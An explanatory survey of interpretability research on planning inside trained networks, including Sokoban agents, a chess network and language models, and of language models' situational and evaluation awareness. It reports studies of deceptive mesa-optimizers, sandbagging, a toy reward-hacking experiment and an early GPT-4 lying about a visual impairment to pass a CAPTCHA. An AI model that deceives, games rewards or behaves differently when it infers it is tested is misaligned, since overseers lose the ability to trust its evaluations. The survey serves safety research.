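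Imitation can also teach the search procedure. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained to solve mazes from the final path alone with models trained on written-out searches. These searches recorded the places visited, the places still to visit and estimates of the remaining distance. Both kinds of model trained only on predicting the next token. The models that had seen searches performed better, and their advantage grew with maze size. Ordinary text rarely contains such complete records, so a model that learns from it has to infer much of the deliberation behind it.

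### Could prediction alone produce a mesa-optimizer?

An imitated agent gets its goal from the text. A mesa-optimizer would bring its own goal to every text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) holds that such a network can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. Some alignment researchers have set out how this might happen, using the example of a model that sees the first part of a surveillance video and has to predict the rest:

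1. Developers cannot directly reward a good world model. They can only reward something that goes with it, such as accurate predictions of the video.
2. Gradient descent favours changes that improve predictions immediately. The network therefore develops heuristics, rough rules that turn its half-finished world model into predictions, and never consists of a world model alone.
3. As the world model improves, the heuristics become more sophisticated, until one of them develops into a general problem-solver.
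4. The problem-solver can work out missing parts of the world model while it runs. It predicts better than the heuristics, so training keeps it.
5. Training measures only the predictions. A problem-solver with an unrelated goal would do equally well if it understood that accurate predictions would serve that goal for now. There are many such goals and only about one accurate world model, so the result is likely to have a goal that nobody intended.

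Even proponents are unsure that heuristics would grow into a problem-solver, because the heuristics may need only limited sophistication. They also concede that working out a world model afresh takes longer than using a stored one, so pressure for speed counts against the argument. The appeal to the number of possible goals has a further weakness, because gradient descent reaches only those on a path of steady improvement. An early, clumsy problem-solver with its own goal would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort a prediction to pursue that goal. This would lower its accuracy, so training would weaken whatever caused the distortion.

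Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts in *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning* that a deceptive mesa-optimizer would predict well if it appeared in the network by magic, but he thinks gradient descent is unlikely to create one. The discussion of *Some Reasons Why a Predictor Wants to Be a Consequentialist* centers on the same disagreement. The piece argues that systems that make choices based on consequences are more general than heuristics, and that the best predictor will need this generality. A critic in the discussion replies that people make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by putting an agent in a box and asking it to predict.

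There is good reason to think that prediction can reward powerful problem-solving. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict them. The best possible prediction may therefore require more ability than the writer had. But a model can search for the right factors without any preference about how the world turns out.

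### Looking ahead for the sake of accuracy

This is the basis of the purely epistemic reply, whose defenders include the alignment researcher Abram Demski. A predictor may represent the future because the future helps it to predict the present. For example, *What's the Plan?* reports that altering a language model's activations at the end of one line of verse can change both the rhyme that ends the next line and the words leading up to it. This looks like planning. But poets choose words with a rhyme in mind, so an accurate predictor has to consider possible rhymes too:

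P(next word | text) = Σᵣ P(r | text) × P(next word | r, text)

Here r stands for each word that might end the line. The predictor looks ahead to every r and weights it by its probability. A planner would instead choose the r that scored highest on some objective and steer the line towards it. If a poet completes the rhyme only 70% of the time, an accurate predictor of that poet should rhyme in about 70% of its continuations, while a planner that aims for rhymes should rhyme nearly always.

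The way language models learn to predict text supports this reply. During that training, the next word in the input comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted, so the model gains nothing by steering the text towards something easier to predict. The notes *Predictive AI* use the term "myopic" for a predictor that makes each output as accurate as possible without regard to how it affects later predictions. The computation inside the network is less short-sighted. Training rewards activations that help the model predict later words, and may even sacrifice a little accuracy on the current word to produce them, but this is different from trying to change the later words.

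A more serious difficulty is that any predictor with limited computing power has to decide what to compute. Choosing the most useful line of thought is a kind of planning, so good prediction may involve some agency. Defenders of the epistemic reply answer that an ordinary network follows a routine fixed by training and does not compare lines of thought by their expected results. Byrnes argues that if no operation in an algorithm happens because of its expected effects on the outside world, the algorithm will not resist being switched off or harm anyone except by freak accident.

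The argument that training on prediction alone can produce a mesa-optimizer thus needs two premises. First, there must be a gradual path to a general problem-solver on which each version predicts well enough to justify the computation it uses. Second, the solver must acquire a goal other than accurate prediction. Neither premise follows from the presence of a world model or from evidence that a network looks ahead.

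The epistemic reply holds only if training never rewards the network for the effects of its outputs and never leaves it with a goal that makes no difference to the loss. The training data cannot rule out such a goal. The first condition is reasonable while a model learns from fixed text, but it fails once developers use reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, because the model's earlier choices then affect its later inputs and how much reward it receives.

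## Planning found inside trained networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. A network that learns the game by reinforcement learning can earn more reward by looking ahead, so several researchers have searched for planners inside such networks.

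### A test for planning

Good play does not prove that a network plans. At the dam, a stored rule and a search through all eight plans both open the gate on the first day. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by the consequences it predicts, and acts on the result. The agent may predict those consequences by any method, so it doesn't need an explicit world model. Their test has three steps:

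1. Train probes to read possible parts of a plan, such as where a box will go, off the network's activations.
2. Watch the readings change while the network runs, and look for signs that it drops bad plans and improves others.
3. Change the plan inside the network and see whether the agent carries out the new one.

They applied this test to a type of agent introduced by Arthur Guez and colleagues in 2019. It has no explicit world model, yet it outperforms MuZero, an agent that plans with one, in Sokoban. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the 8×8 board, so researchers can examine what the network has stored about a particular square.

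### Reading and changing a plan

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Because the correct answers depended on the agent's future moves, the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished the level. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed something that a linear probe could not get directly from the board.

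When drawn as arrows on the board, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first marked out a short route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. These replacements are the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are the weakest part of the case for planning because they are selected examples.

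The evidence that the plans control behaviour is stronger. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the appropriate arrow to the first square of the long route. They removed the arrow once the agent had followed it, so the agent had to find the rest of the long route itself. The route was the agent's own path in some levels and a box's path in others. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

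| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe direction | Agent's path: random direction | Box's path: probe direction | Box's path: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions sometimes worked too, with widely varying results, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is not very impressive. The results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent follows the plan that the probes detect.

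### What the network does with extra time

Extra computing time should help a network if it searches, but not if it looks up a rule. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the plan that the probes read became a more accurate prediction of the agent's later actions. They also tested copies of the network saved during training. The better the probes could read a copy's plan, the more additional levels that copy solved when given five extra steps.

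Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network often paces in a circle at the start of a level before touching a box, even though nothing forces it to wait, and its plan improves as it paces. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so pacing is worthwhile only if the extra computation helps to solve the level.

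The experiments don't establish that the agent understands the value of thinking longer, though its behavior looks that way. Training could have reinforced pacing on difficult boards because it tended to raise the reward, even if the network didn't represent the benefit.

### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan directly from the network's memory, without probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square on the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a certain direction, such as right. Other channels represent the agent's movement in the same way. The researchers call these path channels and found that 59 of the network's 96 channels are of this kind.

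The network extends a path with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. In a corridor of five squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the network first activates "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target. One kernel extends the path forwards. Pushing the box right from square 1 moves it to square 2, so the kernel activates "push right" there. Another kernel extends the path backwards. The box must reach square 4 before it can be pushed onto the target, so this kernel activates "push right" on square 3, which joins the two halves of the path.

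These kernels contain part of a transition model, the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Othello-GPT's board gave only weak evidence of a transition model. Here researchers can identify the weights that encode this rule, even though the network was never trained to predict the next state.

If a wall blocks the corridor, the network puts a negative number on the wall's square. The same kernels pass that number back along the path, which erases the path and leaves room for another route. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the weights that carry this suppression, both routes stayed active.

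To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also edited channels to try to change the agent's next action. This succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5% for a probe, and 53.2% of the time with the agent channels, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The probes had apparently picked up channels that only correlate with the plan. The success rate for the agent channels is low partly because those channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box.

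When the network received the first image of a level ten times before it had to move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to improve it. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4. They examined one network in detail and found the same kinds of kernels in four others they had trained separately.

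### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as the first known mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, and as a "model organism", a simple case that researchers can study in place of a dangerous one. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must search through possible plans and score them with an explicit objective. The network fairly clearly meets the search requirement, since it proposes routes, erases those that fail and selects among the rest.

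The network's objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also serve as a learned value function, an estimate of how good each action is. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles contribute negative ones, the kernels spread both along the paths, and the network takes the stronger path. But the numbers in the path channels do not fall as a path gets longer, even though the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step. The network usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress rival paths. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In the talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say more cautiously that they can identify "sort of a value function".

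The network's objective is partly in its scores and partly in the speed of its search. Someone who read only the scores would conclude that route length has no effect on the network's choices, but it usually takes the shorter route. This matters for attempts to inspect an AI system's goal directly, because the goal isn't all in one place even in a network of 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the smallest GPT-2. The mismatch between the reward and the learned objective is harmless here. The network is a good example of a learned planner, but whether it fully meets the definition depends on how explicit an objective must be.

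### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a hand-written search. They removed the search and examined the network on its own. It chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers.

In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn must take it, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the first move, even though that move doesn't involve h4. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations of one square at a time with those from a slightly different board. Across their puzzles, replacing the activations of the third move's landing square in one of the middle layers had an average effect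 large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares of the first move and of the altered piece, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" also reports how information about a future move reaches the present one. Leela is a transformer, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to copy information, in this case between squares of the board. One attention entry often links the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. A probe, a small model trained on Leela's internal activations, could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

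The researchers chose puzzles where they expected the network to look ahead. They started with 900,000, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela failed, and kept about 22,500. The findings therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does. The findings also concern one good line of play and do not show that the network compares several, so "look-ahead" describes this better than "planning" in Bush and colleagues' sense.

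Leela's network learned by imitating the results of the engine's search. Its training target for each position is how often the search visited each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Language models trained on mazes learned to search from written-out searches, but Leela's network was trained only on the results and still acquired some look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether this look-ahead determines the move by working out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was different. The look-ahead worked much as it does in the puzzles Leela solves, but the network's late layers favour safe play. Of these solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When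 the researchers steered the activations against the preference for safe play, Leela found the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed.

On these puzzles, someone who read the plan in the network's middle layers would have predicted the wrong move. An overseer can't be sure that a network will carry out a harmful plan found in its activations, or that a network showing only harmless behaviour didn't work out anything else.

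### Two conditions for language models

A language model can plan openly by writing down its reasoning, or latently, in its activations, without the plan appearing in the text. Its actions are the words it writes, so the simplest evidence of latent planning is that researchers can often predict later words from its activations, but there are several other explanations for this. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a decoder might recover possible futures from a network. The network may have computed them, it may only represent relations in its environment from which they can be worked out, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them itself.

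Another explanation is that neighbouring words need similar information. In a recipe, knowing that the topic is baking helps predict both the next word and the fifth word after it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 model, using simple predictors of words up to five tokens ahead. If the model had been preparing for later words, the predictors should have relied most on features that training had formed to help at later positions. Instead, they relied more on features that help predict the next word.

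*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must represent a later word or idea, and that representation must cause the model to produce it (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But this is planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which any model can write without knowing which city comes next.

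The main example depends on the choice between "a" and "an". The prompt says that someone who studies living organisms is a biologist, then continues, "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". A model that always chose the more common article would write "a".

Hanna and Ameisen replaced parts of the model with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a part of the model while breaking its activations into features, each of which should respond to one concept. They then traced how these features affected one another. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the prompt activates features for accounting and accountants. These activate features that make the model more likely to write "accountant", which then activate features that favour "an". The intended noun therefore helps to choose the article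 before it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models in this way, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model passed 80% on prompts that called for "an". On those prompts, the two smallest always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. In a similar task, models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer early enough to choose the verb.

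The researchers also changed the planning features. When a model had written "an" correctly, switching these features off made "an" less likely. When it had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change made much difference in prompts that called for "a". "A" is the usual article, so the model can write it without looking ahead, and the plan matters only when "a" would be wrong. Correctly writing "a biologist" is therefore not evidence of planning.

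The "accountant" feature might instead raise the probability of "an" directly, because it happens to resemble the direction for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through the intermediate features. Still, the model plans only one word past the next, and a similar task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

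### Rhymes

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, because the second line has to make sense and also end with the right sound. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "rabbit" feature was active before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected the feature for a chosen word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Both conditions therefore seem to hold over a whole line.

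Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt the researchers derived them from, unlike an analysis of the weights. Haiku's weights are also private, so other researchers have turned to open models.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in Qwen-3. The 14B model rhymes about 60% of the time, but it mostly writes the beginning of the second line before selecting a word to end it. Near the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of verse become active, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line.

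Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by weakening the features for one sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, and the words before it changed too. *What's the Plan?* treats changes like these as signs of planning, but the earlier words may change without helping to set up the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the changed line and asked the model to supply the new rhyme after each. If the changed words had helped to set up the new rhyme, the model should have succeeded more often after the changed line, but it succeeded about equally often after both.

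The larger models did show some shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such a feature while a model was writing an unrelated story sometimes made it write a whole phrase that fit the word, and this happened more often in larger models.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where a model stores the rhyme. They trained probes at the line break between the two lines in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes could read the coming rhyme there. But when the researchers swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B was substantially affected, changing its ending in 63% of attempts at the best layer. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates for individual pairs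 ranging from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy information between words.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, swapping the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the final rhyme. A plan can be read from those activations, but the models don't use it because they can attend to the earlier rhyming word when needed. The 70B model is larger than the Gemma model that does use the line break, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model stores its rhyme in advance. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so even the Gemma result establishes forward planning but not backward planning.

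Early plans may also fail to last. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. They used regression to predict later guesses from the models' activations. The predictions got rapidly worse the further ahead the guess was. Activations from early in a sequence predicted poorly, but those from later in the sequence predicted a number eight tokens ahead much better. Yan and colleagues explain that a model is uncertain after a human's prompt, so it begins with a rough plan and revises it as its own text accumulates.

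This should make us cautious about reading a model's intentions from its first few words, but the experiment did not change any activations. The models also always chose their most probable next token, which can produce repetitive text that is easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point using a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Anyone could predict its next numbers without finding a plan.

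### Larger models and lasting goals

Most of these language experiments used small models because open transcoders are scarce for large ones. Hanna and Ameisen say that Qwen-3 14B struggles with tasks that would require complex plans. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, studies a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It describes a method for listing words that the model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in these lists when the model's output did not mention them. Suppressing the part of the activations that the method identifies left the model fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning.

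Large models therefore do some of their deliberation without writing it down. This does not show that they plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, since a model can represent "leverage" only because it has recognised an opportunity in the story it is reading. To show planning, researchers would have to find a representation of an outcome, such as a successful threat, and show that it shaped the steps leading to that outcome.

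We also can't extrapolate from planning in grammar to planning in long tasks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyses models' answers on a benchmark of planning problems and finds that they fit two separate abilities better than one. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes, and conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most for training loss.

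The kind of training may affect planning more than a network's size does. A Sokoban network with 1.28 million parameters plans about 50 moves ahead, while a language model with 14 billion barely plans beyond the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may push it to plan more than training on fixed text does. The comparison fits this idea but can't confirm it, because Sokoban is also far simpler than text, with a few rules and a reward for solving each level.

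None of these networks has shown a lasting goal. The plan to write "accountant" ends two words later. The Sokoban plan ends with the level, and its destination comes from the target squares, which change with every level. Carlsmith's schemer would need an aim that stays the same and shapes its plans across many situations, including ones that never mention it. To identify such an aim, researchers would need to find a representation that is active across unrelated tasks and show that changing it changes the plans in each one.

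Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could begin looking for a hidden goal by tracing back from a broader act, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, instead of from a single word, because the goal may never lead to one telltale word. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that represents that act.

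## How a model of the world comes to include the model itself

Carlsmith's schemer needs a lasting aim and must also know that it is in training. A Sokoban network cannot learn this, because nothing in its data concerns neural networks or the people who train them. A language model's data include research papers on how companies train and test language models, the code for those tests, and news about earlier models. If predicting text rewards a model for representing the world the text describes, it also rewards the model for representing language models, which are part of that world.

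Language models already know a great deal about deep learning, but they apply that knowledge unreliably. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect the most capable systems to get better at picking out the knowledge that bears on their own position, because doing well on a wide range of real tasks requires it. They call this skill situational awareness, a term they take from Ajeya Cotra (2022). A system with a lot of it could act on the knowledge that it is a machine learning system, guess which data and algorithms its developers used, and predict which behaviour its supervisors would like. The term refers to usable knowledge, not to consciousness.

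### Self-locating knowledge

Knowing about language models is different from knowing that one is a language model. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the actor Brad Pitt, who wakes up with extreme amnesia. If he reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

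A model might know that models of a certain type pass a safety test by giving a certain answer, but it can use this to pass the test only if it believes it is a model of that type. Berglund and colleagues therefore call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They add that the stages may look identical to the model, in which case no amount of knowledge would let it tell them apart.

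Training may not lead a model to take the last step. When a model learns from books and web pages, somebody else has nearly always written the next word, so a model that treated every text as being about others would predict just as well. Berglund and colleagues think self-locating knowledge might emerge at this stage anyway, because it would make the model's internal picture of the world more precise. But greater precision lowers the training loss only where it improves the predictions. Berglund and colleagues also say that self-knowledge might improve the predictions, but they leave the question open.

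The later stages of training are a better reason to expect a model to represent itself, because developers then reward it for its own answers. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model answering questions gets more reward if it can tell what it knows. A model that follows requests benefits from understanding what people usually want from AI systems and how such systems tend to fail. A model choosing between two actions also benefits from knowing which one it can carry out. If models gain self-locating knowledge mainly this way, they should show more of it after this training than before.

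### Acting on facts from training

To use what it has read about a test, a model has to recall the information when nothing in the prompt refers to it. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning. To measure it, they fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. The Pangolin chatbot, for example, answers in German. The models never saw Pangolin answer a question. The researchers then asked, in English, how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question, such as one about the weather, and counted a German reply as correct. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

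At first this failed. After reading 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model was right at most 6% of the time, up from 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 ways. Accuracy rose to 17%, and it also rose with model size. A harder version left Pangolin's name out of the question. Some documents said Pangolin was made by a company called Latent AI, others said it answered in German, and the model had to answer as Latent AI's assistant. The best model was right 9% of the time. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

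In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write film reviews. The reward had a deliberate flaw:

reward = sentiment (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. A copy that had read the same documents except those about Pangolin never discovered the flaw, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95. This is a toy version of a worrying possibility, that a system could exploit a weakness in its training because it had read about it.

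These experiments leave out the step that Brad Pitt was missing, working out that a description applies to oneself, because the prompt told the model which chatbot to imitate. The models also already knew German. Berglund and colleagues accept that even a score close to 100% would not imply a dangerous form of situational awareness.

### Questions about the model itself

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested the missing step by asking models about their own architecture and training, but the results were inconclusive. Ngo and colleagues later asked a March 2023 version of GPT-4 these questions, and it answered 85% correctly. They also describe a case from OpenAI's testing in which an early GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told a person that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. This case is closer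 than the question-answering tests to Brad Pitt reaching for his medicine, because the model used a fact about itself to choose an action.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests many aspects of self-knowledge. In one part, a model has to tell whether each of 400 questions is typical of testing or of real use, with half of each kind. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put these questions to 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%.

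In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones, using 500 recorded conversations. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen test conversation a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. The conversations came from a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, in which people scored 0.819.

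A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the later training that makes a predictor follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. We would expect this if it is the later stages of training that reward a model for applying its knowledge to itself, but instruction tuning also makes models better at answering any question.

### Probes for "test" and "deployment"

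Asking a model whether it is being tested gives it a hint that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided this problem by reading the activations of the open model Llama-3.3-70B. For one probe, they paired questions such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation with the answers "yes" and "no", then used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. A prompt whose activations point along that direction counts as test-like.

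On the Situational Awareness Dataset, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four sets of prompts used to test models for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. If the probe detects information that the model uses, the model could often recognise that it is being tested.

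To find out whether the model uses what the probe found, the researchers studied sandbagging, which is deliberately performing poorly on a test of dangerous abilities. The model answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when instructed to sandbag. Adding the probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. The best of 15 other directions recovered 25%, but one that corresponded to Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%. These results are weak evidence that the probe had found something that controls the model's behaviour.

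Manek applied the same method to the 11 open models. The table shows each model's best probe score beside its accuracy when asked directly.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
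| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The table does not support an earlier study's report that evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, grows steadily with model size. The scores fall with size in the Gemma family and go up and down in the Qwen family. The highest probe score belongs to one of the smallest models, which gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions and was right about half the time when it did.

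In Qwen and Gemma, the layer where the probe works best changes with model size. In small models it is usually near the last layer, and in the two largest Qwen models it is within the first few. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction as a general property of the prompt. A simpler explanation is that activations this early in the network still mostly reflect the words themselves, so the probe may be picking up vocabulary.

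### The style of a test

Test questions are often recognizable by their format. They may offer options labelled A to D or state a neat mathematical problem, while real users write "hey can you fix this". A probe that detected tidy formatting would separate the two sets of prompts very well, even if the model had no representation of being tested.

Viliana Devbunova reported in 2026 that standard probes mostly track format, and built a set of prompts to separate a prompt's format from whether it is a test. The set contains test questions and real requests, each in both benchmark and casual styles. When Nayan and colleagues ran their models on it, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the ordinary conversations to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Some models correctly labelled more than 90% of the benchmark-style test prompts but almost none of the benchmark-style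 real requests, because they had been recognising the style.

Those figures come from the models' answers, so they don't settle what the networks represent. Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on the original questions of the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on reworded versions. Rewording cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers conclude that rewording disrupts the answer and leaves the internal distinction intact. But a reworded question has the same subject, so a probe that had learned which subjects come up in tests would also still work. Devbunova found that a probe trained on pairs matched for format recovers a signal about context, which is better evidence that networks represent more than style.

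### Behaviour and spoken acknowledgement

Evaluators would most like to know whether a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests under several framings. The models complied 18.0% of the time without any framing, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Both framings seem to make models more careful, which doesn't fit the idea that they behave best only in tests.

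They also changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. Pushing them towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect, so the representation does affect behaviour in this model. But a schemer would show the opposite effect, because it would behave better when it thought it was being tested. Perhaps the model treats a harmful request in a test as less serious. They also found that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 flatly refused 16.5% of requests when told they were real and 10.7% of the same requests when told they were hypothetical.

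A model may also say that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such remarks with the models' activations. They built a direction in the activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six open models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. GPT-5.4 then scored 3,000 responses from each model to an honesty benchmark, from 0 (no sign of awareness of the test) to 3 (a strategic response to it). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and for one model 99.8% did.

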